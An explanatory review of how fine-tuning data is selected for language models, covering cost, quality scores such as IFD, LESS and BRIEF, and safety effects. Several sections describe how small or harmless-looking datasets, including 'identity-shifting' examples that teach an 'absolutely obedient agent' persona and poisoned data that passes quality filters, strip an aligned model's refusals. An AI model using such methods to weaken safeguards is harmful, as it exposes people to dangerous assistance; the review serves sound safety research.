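# Selecting fine-tuning data for language models by quality and safety

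## Why the choice of fine-tuning data affects cost and safety

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies and researchers use it to give a general model a particular skill, such as writing database queries, to adapt it to a language or subject, or to teach it a standard of behaviour. The dataset may contain ten examples or a million. Data selection means choosing which of the available examples to train on. The usual motive is cost, since training on fewer examples takes less computing time. Safety is a newer motive, because fine-tuning can also change behaviour that nobody intended to change, including how readily the model helps with harmful requests.

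### From examples to parameter changes

In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt with the response that the model ought to give. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is low when the model gives the target response a high probability:

ℓ(θ, z) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

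Here z is the example, x its prompt, y its response, and θ the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. A target token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0.

The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate. In practice, each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and a full pass through the dataset is called an epoch. The model uses the same parameters for every task, and nothing in this procedure keeps its other behaviour fixed, so a step that improves summaries may also change its response to a question about explosives.

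Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adapters, which much fine-tuning now uses instead. The method freezes each original weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A square matrix of 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while two factors of rank 4 have 98,304 in total. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes but made training only about 25 per cent faster. Every example still has to pass through the whole model, so using fewer examples remains one of the main ways to reduce cost.

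### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

An aligned model is one that its developer has trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers use both example responses and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between responses guide the training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how well aligned models keep refusing harmful requests after further training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on several datasets, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each response for harm on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses rated 5, the most harmful, before and after fine-tuning.

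| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "identity-shifting" examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, general instructions | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

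Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five gradient steps for Llama-2. The identity-shifting examples contained no toxic text. They taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to begin its answers to harmless requests with a fixed phrase of agreement. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged these examples.

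The last two rows matter most to an ordinary user. Alpaca and Dolly are widely used collections of instructions and answers meant to make models more helpful. Training for a single epoch on either one weakened the refusals of both models. The damage was much smaller than from deliberate attacks, and larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made it worse.

The models in those experiments are now old, but Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found the same weakness in newer ones. They generated 1,000 harmless prompts and responses, checked that none touched on a safety topic, and translated the set from English into eight other languages. They then trained low-rank adapters on six small models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested them on SORRY-Bench,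 a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2 per cent of the English requests. It complied with 65.5 per cent after one epoch on the English data and 76.8 per cent after one epoch on the Hindi translation. A gentler adapter setting reduced these figures to 44.1 and 44.8 per cent, still well above the original rate.

Fine-tuning did not always make models more compliant with harmful prompts. Qwen3-0.6B's compliance rate fell from 83.2 per cent to 69.8 per cent after training on the English data, and to 36.5 per cent after training on the Hindi data. This may not be an improvement, because the model also became less willing to answer harmless prompts, which Hawkins and colleagues read as a possible sign of general decay. Translation quality also complicates the comparison, since reviewers judged 17 per cent of the sampled Irish training examples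 inaccurate, against 2 per cent or less in every other language. Even so, near-identical content had very different effects on different models, which someone reading only the text would not have predicted.

### What the safety figures measure

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers unsafely. The "attack" may be elaborate or just the plain request. Since a test can produce thousands of responses, researchers usually use software to judge them. The crudest method searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every response without one as a successful attack. Another method uses a safety classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A third gives a general language model a written rubric, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-4.

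These evaluators give different results for the same responses. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight of them to 1,040 responses from two Llama models under an attack that appends a computer-generated string to each request. One researcher's own labels gave success rates of 4.2 and 5.0 per cent for the two models. The evaluators' figures ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and two evaluators differed on which model was weaker. Part of the difference came from what each counted as harm. A phrase-matcher, for example, counts an absurd fake news story as a success, though the story could hardly mislead anyone.

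A harmful score also measures harmful output, but some papers report it as a percentage of responses and others as an average rating from 1 to 5. Turning ratings into a rate requires a cutoff. On one set of ratings, Wan and colleagues obtained a success rate of 4.6 per cent when they counted ratings of 3 or higher, and 1.3 per cent when they counted only 5s. Qi and colleagues counted only 5s, so their percentages are not comparable with those of a study that counts from 3.

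Automatic judges make larger errors on harder cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared them with 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. The sample overstates how often judges err in ordinary use, because it contained only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful, many of them produced by deliberate attacks. Small differences in attack success rate are still doubtful evidence, especially between studies, and a large change measured with the same evaluator is more reliable.

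A claim that some choice of data makes a model safer needs measurements of both attack success rate and over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they contain an alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. Researchers measure over-refusal by giving the model harmless prompts that look suspicious and counting refusals. *XSTest* (2023) found that GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent of such prompts and partly refused another 2 per cent. *OR-Bench* (2024) is larger, with 80,000 such prompts and 600 toxic prompts as a control.

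### Three selection problems

Fine-tuning data presents three different selection problems, and a method that solves one may be useless for another.

The oldest aim of data selection is to keep the most useful task data, the examples from which a user wants the model to learn a skill or a domain. The goal is to find a core subset, a small part of the dataset that can replace the whole in training with little or no loss of performance. Safety need not be one of the selection criteria.

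Users can also filter the same pool for safety by removing safety-degrading examples, which make the model more willing to answer harmful requests whether or not their text looks harmful. Some of these examples may also be useful for the task, and when they are removed, the model loses some of the skill the user is training it for.

Safety examples are chosen from a separate pool, mostly harmful requests paired with refusals. Qi and colleagues mixed such examples into the Alpaca dataset before fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on it. Without any safety examples, 31.8 per cent of the model's responses received the worst rating. The share fell to 21.8 per cent with 250 safety examples and 19.7 per cent with 500, but was 22.1 per cent with 1,000, far above the original model's 5.5 per cent. Adding more safety data of the same kind had stopped helping, which is some reason to consider which examples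 to include as well as how many.

All three problems have a common form, which Yin and Rush (2024) state for task performance in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. The goal is to choose a subset S of at most K examples from a dataset D so that the model trained on S performs best on the target task, where K is the selection budget. Nobody can train a model on every possible subset, so most methods score each example, rank them, and keep the top K. To remove damaging data, a method instead ranks examples by estimated harm and discards the top of the list.

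Yin and Rush name two assumptions behind the shortcut of scoring each example separately. The first is that adding an example never makes performance worse and helps less as the set grows. The second is that the examples used for scoring resemble those of the final test. If safety counts as part of performance, the results on Alpaca and Dolly contradict the first assumption, because adding data made the model less safe. Separate scoring also misses repetition, so two near-copies of an excellent example both rank high even though the second adds little.

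### What selection saves and what it costs

For a fixed model and examples of similar length, training cost rises roughly in line with the number of examples. Each one needs a forward pass, in which the model computes its probabilities, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much work. Halving the dataset therefore roughly halves the bill for an epoch. Scoring, however, usually has to cover the whole pool, including all the examples that will never reach training:

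total cost = (cost of training on one example × K) + (cost of scoring one example × size of the pool)

Suppose we select 5,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 and measure compute in units of one forward pass, counting training on one example as three units. Training for one epoch takes 300,000 units on the whole pool and 15,000 on the selected examples. If scoring takes one forward pass per example, selection adds 100,000 units, for a total of 115,000, much less than training on the whole pool. If scoring requires each example's gradient from the same model, selection adds 300,000 units, and the total of 315,000 is more than training on the whole pool would take.

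Yin and Rush tested this trade-off by training over 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. When they counted only the compute used for training, the best selector was LESS, which compares the gradients of candidate examples with those of a few target examples. When they also counted the compute used for scoring, simple word matching and small text-embedding models did better for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They estimated that gradient scoring is worth the compute when the model being trained is about ten times the size of the model that does the scoring. It can also be worthwhile when one set of gradients serves many tasks, about 20 in one of their settings. For LESS, preparation and computing the gradients took 54 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and ranking the examples took under a minute.

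Those results concern scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. A developer who wants to preserve a model's refusals has a different goal, and may reasonably accept a filter that uses more compute than it saves. The compute needed for gradients is also falling. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors by computing gradients for only the last part of the model.

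### Predicting an example's effect on safety

Gradients are attractive for safety work because they describe how training on an example would change the model, regardless of how its text looks. Many methods use the same piece of calculus, which *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out for machine learning in general.

Let L be a safety loss, for instance the average loss on a reference set of refusals to harmful requests. L is low when the model finds those refusals probable. One training step on example z moves the parameters from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ, z). For a short step, the change in L is close to the gradient of L multiplied by the movement:

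L(θ′) − L(θ) ≈ ∇L(θ) · (θ′ − θ)

Substituting the movement gives the first-order rule:

change in safety loss ≈ −η ∇L(θ) · ∇ℓ(θ, z)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The step lowers the safety loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, the safety gradient is (1, 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. For a training example with the gradient (−0.6, 0.8), the inner product is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6, so a step on that example changes the safety loss by −0.1 × (−0.6) = +0.06 to first order, making refusals less probable. An example with the gradient (0.6, 0.8) would lower the loss by the same amount, and one with the gradient (0, 1) would not change it to first order. A filter using this calculation would discard the first example, even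 if its text looked harmless.

The rule is an approximation, and the part it leaves out grows with the square of the learning rate. Garima and colleagues compared predicted with actual changes in loss for single steps and found a correlation of 0.978. However, their network recognised handwritten digits and had only 240,000 parameters, while a language model may have tens of thousands of times as many.

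Real training also differs from the one-example step. Each update uses the average gradient of a batch, so each example contributes only part of the change. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter, so the formula must use the rescaled step. Both gradients also change during training, so a score computed at the start can become outdated. Garima and colleagues addressed this by summing the inner products at several saved stages of training. This takes more computation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, cautions that using only a few stages may reduce accuracy.

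The ranking of training data can also change with the reference set used to measure safety loss. For example, loss on a set of refusals about weapons may be a poor measure of how the model handles requests about fraud. A rise in loss also doesn't show how much the model's behaviour will change. After a rise of 0.06, the model may still refuse every request it refused before, or it may comply with several that it had only narrowly refused.

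## Choosing a small training set for quality alone

The best-known case for fine-tuning on very little data is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on only 1,000 prompts paired with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. They reasoned that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in the first, general stage of training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it the style and format of a helpful answer, which should not take many examples.

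### A thousand examples chosen by hand

Zhou and colleagues took 400 of their 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit writing forum and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They sampled Stack Exchange across many subjects, taking the highest-scoring questions whose best answer scored at least 10. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, as well as those written in the first person or dependent on other answers. The final set has widely varied prompts but responses that are similar in style.

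Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's response, or saw no significant difference, in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of those with OpenAI's older DaVinci003. These figures are generous to LIMA because they include ties, and workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57 per cent of its comparisons. Workers tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, which is a fairer comparison.

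To find out what made the small set work, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of 2,000 examples and had ChatGPT rate the responses from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data scored half a point higher than the one trained on unfiltered data from the same sites. It also scored higher than a model trained on wikiHow articles, which are equally polished but have prompts that are nearly all "how to" questions. The two sources differ in other ways too. Adding examples without adding variety helped little.

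Preference votes may overstate what a model has learned. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's examples with one trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model got many new problems of the same kind wrong, yet GPT-4o, judging by LIMA's own instructions, preferred its responses more often than the other model's. A thousand general examples can evidently teach a model to sound helpful without teaching it a particular skill.

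LIMA's training set also included 13 prompts with toxic or malicious content, for which Zhou and colleagues wrote full or partial refusals with an explanation. They then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80 per cent of its responses safe. Ten of these prompts had malicious intent, and the model responded safely to six of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was only implied. The test shows that a handful of refusals can produce some safe behaviour in a model that had no safety training. It does not show whether an aligned model would keep its refusals after training on such a set, and it did not measure over-refusal.

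### Ratings, loss gaps and diversity

Writing and picking examples by hand is slow, so most later work automates the choice. One way is to have a strong model rate each example. *AlpaGasus* (2023) describes a filter for the Alpaca data in which ChatGPT scores each combination of instruction, input and response from 0 to 5, and only examples above a threshold go into training. With a threshold of 4, an example that asks for three uses of baking soda and gets three correct ones might score 5 and stay. One that asks for a shorter paragraph but gets a longer one might score 2 and be removed. Training is otherwise the same as for Alpaca, so any difference in the result comes from the data.

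The rating of a response is a poor guide to how demanding the instruction was. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) introduces Deita, which selects for complexity and diversity as well as quality. "Define inflation" and "Explain to a pensioner how inflation affects a fixed annuity, with figures" might both have excellent responses, but the second ranks higher because it is more complex. The Deita models matched or beat the best open models of the time, which were trained on about ten times as many examples.

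Another approach needs no outside judge and uses the loss of the model itself. Instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, compares how well the model predicts a response with and without the instruction in front of it:

IFD = PPL(response given instruction) / PPL(response alone)

PPL, or perplexity, is the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose a response has an average loss of 2.0 on its own and 1.2 after the instruction. Its IFD is e^(1.2 − 2.0), or 0.45, which means the instruction made the response much easier to predict. If the loss fell only to 1.9, the IFD would be 0.90. The method keeps examples with high scores, on the view that the model still has something to learn about following those instructions. A score above 1 means the instruction made the response less probable, which may mean the two don't match. The highest-scoring examples can therefore include bad ones.

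Some descriptions of IFD divide the losses and others divide the perplexities, which can change which examples appear harder. Suppose the loss falls from 4 to 3 on one example and from 1 to 0.6 on another. Dividing the losses gives 0.75 and 0.60, so the first example appears harder. Dividing the perplexities gives 0.37 and 0.67, so the second does. Superfiltering, a variant from 2024, reduces computation by calculating the scores with a much smaller model than the one being trained.

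Selecting examples by ratings or loss gaps can still produce near-copies, which a diversity rule can reduce. Suppose the budget is two examples and the candidates are two questions about boiling eggs, rated 4.9 and 4.8, and one about tenancy law, rated 4.5. Ranking by rating alone selects both egg questions. A diversity rule first uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. It then skips any example whose similarity to one already selected is above 0.9. If the two egg questions have a similarity of 0.97, the rule skips the second and selects the tenancy question instead.

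### LESS: comparing gradients with a few target examples

These scores take no account of what the user wants the model to do. LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for training data that would lower the loss on a few target examples. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, re-implemented it with the following steps:

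1. Warm-up training. They trained low-rank adapters on 10,000 random examples from the pool for four epochs and saved the model after each one. Gradients from a model that has begun to adapt to the data are a better guide to the rest of training than gradients from the untouched model.
2. Gradients. At each of the four saved stages they computed the gradient of every target example. For every candidate they computed the rescaled step that the Adam optimiser would take.
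3. Projection. Each gradient has over 100 million entries, too many to store for a whole pool. Multiplying it by a random matrix of +1s and −1s reduces it to 8,192 numbers and roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
4. Similarity. For each pair of target and candidate they computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. They averaged it over the saved stages, with more weight on stages where the learning rate was higher.

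In the final step of the original version, each candidate's score is its highest similarity to any target, and the top 5 per cent of the pool, 13,533 examples, is used for training. If two saved stages have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a candidate whose similarity to one target is 0.5 at the first stage and 0.2 at the second has a weighted similarity to that target of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. If its weighted similarity to every other target is only 0.10, its final score is still 0.38.

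This applies the first-order rule for changes in loss to Adam's step but ignores the length of both vectors, so a candidate can't rank high just because its gradient is large.

When candidates are ranked by their highest similarity to any target, the close neighbours of one target can fill the whole budget. Nayak and colleagues found that this rule consistently did worse than the alternatives. A round-robin rule, which picks the nearest remaining candidate for each target in turn, worked better at small budgets. With eight targets and a budget of 500, it picks 62 or 63 training examples for each target.

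They also tested whether training on examples closer to the targets gives better results. They sorted a pool of about 198,000 examples into ten bands by distance from the targets and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band, doing this for each of three ways of representing the data. With LESS, loss on the target examples rose steadily with distance. With text embeddings and with the model's own activations, the relation was weak or inconsistent. However, lower loss did not always mean better test scores. In the nearest band, text embeddings gave better scores than LESS on four of five tasks, although loss on the targets was much higher.

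### BRIEF: matching the whole dataset in two respects

LESS chooses data for one task at a time. To find a core subset for general use, one can look for a few examples whose combined gradient is close to the gradient of all the data. Suppose eight examples fall into three groups, of three, three and two, and the examples within each group have the same gradient. One example from each group, weighted 3, 3 and 2 respectively, reproduces the full gradient exactly. CRAIG, an established method of this kind, searches for such representatives in real data.

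Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIEF*, argue that matching the total gradient can hide large errors. They split the loss of an example into two parts:

total loss = loss on the response alone + log IFD

BRIEF treats the first part as reflecting the knowledge in the response and the second as reflecting how well the model follows the instruction. Each part has its own gradient. Suppose a subset's error along one direction is +3 for the knowledge gradient and −3 for the instruction gradient. The total error is zero, but the subset represents neither part well. BRIEF therefore minimises the sum of the sizes of the two errors, which cannot cancel.

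The search has two levels. The outer level sets a number α between 0 and 1, which divides the permitted error between knowledge and instruction-following. For a given α, the inner level measures the distance between two examples as

distance = (knowledge distance / α) + (instruction distance / (1 − α))

At α = 0.8 the weights are 1.25 and 5, so differences in instruction-following count four times as much as differences in knowledge. The inner level then repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the total distance from each pool example to its nearest chosen representative. A representative's weight is the number of pool examples nearest to it. The outer level compares two values of α, discards the third of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats until the range is very small. In the main experiment it settled on 0.612, which also gave the best test results of the values Shen and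 colleagues tried.

Adding examples greedily in this way achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reduction in distance. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the theory defines distance as the largest gap between two gradients across all settings of the model's parameters, while the procedure measures gradients on a single warmed-up model.

Shen and colleagues summarise their results as 3 times less compute and 5 per cent higher accuracy. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on data from the Tülu 3 mixture, which has about 900,000 examples, and averaged the scores from nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The table gives the average score, followed by the total compute, including selection, in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

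| Training data | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 40.9 / 29.0 | 42.0 / 60.9 | 42.9 / 123.6 |
| Random 5% | 36.5 / 1.6 | 37.2 / 3.1 | 38.4 / 6.1 |
| CRAIG 5% | 36.9 / 15.5 | 37.9 / 17.2 | 38.9 / 20.3 |
| BRIEF 5% | 40.0 / 27.7 | 41.1 / 29.0 | 42.1 / 32.2 |

At four epochs, BRIEF used about a quarter of the compute of full training and scored 0.8 points lower. The saving grows with the number of epochs, because selection uses about 26 units of compute however long the training lasts. A single epoch saves almost nothing. With 29 units, a developer could train on everything once and score 40.9, or use BRIEF with two epochs and score 41.1.

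Full training scored higher than BRIEF at every length in this experiment, so the claim of higher accuracy cannot refer to full training. BRIEF beat a random 5 per cent sample by 3.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.3 on Qwen3-4B and 2.4 on Mistral-Nemo-12B, which are large gains for the same number of examples. But a random sample five times as large would have needed about as much total compute as BRIEF did at four epochs, and the compute figures cover only random samples of equal size. The comparison with LESS, which scored 38.8 at four epochs, is also uneven. Shen and colleagues gave LESS five target examples from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but evaluated it on all nine tests. LESS beat BRIEF by 3 points on MMLU.

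### Which methods still beat random choice

Most selection methods were first shown to work by choosing around 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000, but developers of widely used models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods on pools of up to 5.8 million examples, built from the data sources of the open Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 models.

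One of the nine was RDS+, their own variant of an older and simpler idea. It runs each example through the model once and averages the last layer's activations over all tokens, giving later tokens more weight because they reflect more of the text. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. RDS+ then compares the resulting vector with those of the target examples, without computing gradients.

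The table shows Llama-2-7B's average scores on seven tests. In the first two columns, each test has its own training set and model, and in the last column, one model is used for all seven. The random baseline draws equally from each source in the pool.

| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
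| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Text embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

RDS+ and the GTR embeddings did better with a larger pool, as a good selector should when it has more to choose from, but IFD and highest-loss selection did worse. IFD's average combines very different results on different tests. With 326,000 examples, it scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, against 43.2 for random selection. On SQuAD, a reading test, it scored 17.0 against 87.9. An independent "quality" score can amount to a preference for one kind of text. IFD had selected a large share of conversations between users and ChatGPT, which suit a chat test but help little with extracting short answers from a passage.

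RDS+ had a smaller advantage with stronger data and a newer model. When Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 sources to train Llama-3.1-8B, RDS+ scored 76.1 and random selection scored 74.7. The choice of target examples also mattered much more here. With difficult chat prompts from the Arena Hard benchmark as targets, RDS+ had scored 50.4 on the older pool, close to its best result, but it scored 67.3 on the Tülu 3 pool, far below random selection. Every score except the random baselines comes from a single training run, so gaps of half a point mean little.

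Counting the compute used for scoring changes the comparison again. By Ivison and colleagues' formulas, choosing 10,000 examples from the full pool with RDS+ and training on them takes as much compute as training on about 1.9 million random examples. For 326,000 selected examples, the equivalent is about 2.3 million. They found that RDS+ began to justify its scoring compute at roughly that point, and from there on it beat random selection by about two points on average while using less compute. By the same formulas, computing gradients for LESS at three saved stages takes one and a half times as much compute as training on the whole pool for two epochs. LESS required too much compute for Ivison and colleagues to run it on 5.8 million examples.

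Smaller scoring models could reduce the computation needed to select data. In a separate test with a pool of 100,000 examples, eight models trained on data selected by a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 for the best selector, which had 7 billion parameters. Nayak and colleagues found that models with as few as 135 million parameters can compute useful gradients for LESS.

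In their re-test, Nayak and colleagues also varied the budget, using the round-robin rule to choose between 500 and 10,000 examples and training Llama-2-7B on them. LESS did best on three of five tasks and activations did best on school mathematics, while random selection was competitive on coding at the larger budgets. Gains over random selection were generally greatest at the smallest budgets and shrank as the budget grew. When they changed the candidate pool to Dolci Instruct, a newer collection, text embeddings and activations matched or beat LESS on test scores, and no selection rule kept a consistent advantage. In some settings, even the strongest methods did not improve on the model before fine-tuning.

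Nayak and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much selection can gain over random choice. Its main term shrinks as the budget B grows, in proportion to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the data. This matches the direction of their results but explains little of their size. With the 8,192 dimensions of LESS, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers that term by less than 0.04 per cent, though the effective number of dimensions may be far smaller. The proof also assumes a loss with a single smooth minimum, which language models do not have.

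Another 2026 result is more favourable to selection from large pools. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compresses the activation vectors before comparing them. With 70,000 examples out of 2 million, the better variant of its method scored an average of 0.71 points higher than training on the whole pool across four tests, and 1.36 points higher than RDS+. RDS+ therefore fell about 0.65 points short of full training, whereas on the Tülu 2 pool it had matched full training with about 6 per cent of the data.

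When the compute used for scoring is counted, RDS+ has the best evidence of an advantage over random selection at large budgets, but that advantage depends on suitable target examples. Gradient methods make more sense when the budget is a few thousand examples. IFD is hard to recommend for general use because random selection beat it at every scale Ivison and colleagues tried.

### What a quality score says about safety

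None of these scores measures whether an example will weaken a model's refusals. IFD depends only on two losses, so a cake recipe and instructions for poisoning someone receive the same score if their losses are the same. LESS and RDS+ favour examples that resemble the target examples, and targets drawn from mathematics or reading tests contain no refusals. ChatGPT might give an openly harmful response a low rating, but AlpaGasus prompts it to rate the assistant's performance on the instruction, not how training on the example would affect the model. Alpaca, the dataset that AlpaGasus filters, is one of those that weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

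Selecting for quality may also discard safety data that was included on purpose. Three collections that teach models to decline or safely handle certain requests supply 110,983 of the 939,344 examples in the official Tülu 3 mixture, or about 12 per cent. Ivison and colleagues replaced that mixture with one of the same size, chosen to match seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, reading and chat. A model trained on the new mixture scored 2.8 points higher on average. They did not analyse its safety, so it may also refuse fewer harmful requests. BRIEF kept only 5 per cent of the official mixture, and Shen and colleagues' nine tests do not cover harmful requests either.

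Quality selection can also miss deliberate tampering. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it drops most openly harmful text but can let through text that an attacker has written to score well. To catch such examples, a filter would have to estimate their effect on safety directly, for instance by comparing their gradients with those of known harmful responses.

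## Harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for ordinary examples in Alpaca and Dolly that erode safety. They first used keywords to remove examples with malicious prompts or openly harmful content, and examples written to teach refusals. They then scored each remaining example on two measures of its similarity, inside the model, to known harmful responses.

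### Harmful and safe references

The reference set contained ten of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues had used. Each of the ten was a request for help with an illegal activity, paired with a harmful answer.

One score compares hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. He et al. used the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each response, because it can reflect all the preceding text. They selected the candidates whose hidden states had the highest cosine similarity to those of the harmful references. This method needs only one forward pass per example, but two examples with similar hidden states may change the model in different ways.

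The other score compares gradients, and so estimates the change itself:

risk(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Here g(z) is the gradient of candidate z, scaled to a length of 1. g_harm is the average gradient of the ten harmful references, and g_safe is the average gradient for the same requests paired with safe responses, which refuse or explain why the model will not help. By the first-order rule, g(z) · g_harm estimates how much a training step on z would raise the probability of the harmful answers, and g(z) · g_safe does the same for the safe ones. An example scores high if training on it would favour harmful answers over safe ones.

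The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of each response, because the first few words usually show whether a model is refusing. In a test of these settings, training on the 100 highest-scoring examples gave an attack success rate of 54.8 per cent with ten tokens and 44.8 per cent with five. Changing the references had a larger effect. The rate was 17.1 per cent with five harmful references instead of ten, and 40.2 per cent with ten references about hate speech.

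The safe references help because a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request are both fluent English on the same subject, and a candidate may resemble both for that reason alone. Suppose candidate A has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful references and 0.28 to the safe ones, while candidate B has 0.20 and 0.05. Ranking by the harmful references alone puts A first. The two-sided score is 0.02 for A and 0.15 for B, so it ranks B first.

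The ranking failed when it used only harmful references. Fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1 per cent, compared with 46.6 per cent for the 100 highest-ranked. The order was more clearly backwards on Dolly, with 47.9 per cent for the lowest-ranked and 4.9 per cent for the highest-ranked. Adding the safe references corrected the order on both datasets.

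### A hundred examples that undo safety training

In the main experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-2-7b-Chat for five epochs on each set of 100 examples. They tested each resulting model on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-3.5 rated the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The original model's attack success rate was zero. The table gives the average rate over five training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

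| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 highest by hidden state | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| 100 highest by gradient | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| 100 lowest by gradient | 3.8% (1.3) | 17.5% (12.0) |
| Whole dataset, one epoch | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

The 100 Alpaca examples nearest to the harmful references by hidden state did about twice as much damage as the whole dataset. Some of that gap may come from batch size, since the runs on whole datasets used larger batches, which tend to do less damage. The selected examples also did more damage than 100 openly harmful ones, which gave a rate of 65.8 per cent. But when He and colleagues searched the responses for refusal phrases instead, the rates were almost the same, at 94.6 and 95.3 per cent. The two models had stopped refusing to about the same extent, and differed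 mainly in how harmful GPT-3.5 judged their answers to be.

The gradient score was more consistent across datasets than the hidden-state score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the hidden-state score ranked examples in the wrong order. Fine-tuning on its top 100 examples gave an attack success rate of 18.3 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for its bottom 100. With the gradient score, the rate was 53.4 per cent for the top set and 19.4 per cent for the bottom set.

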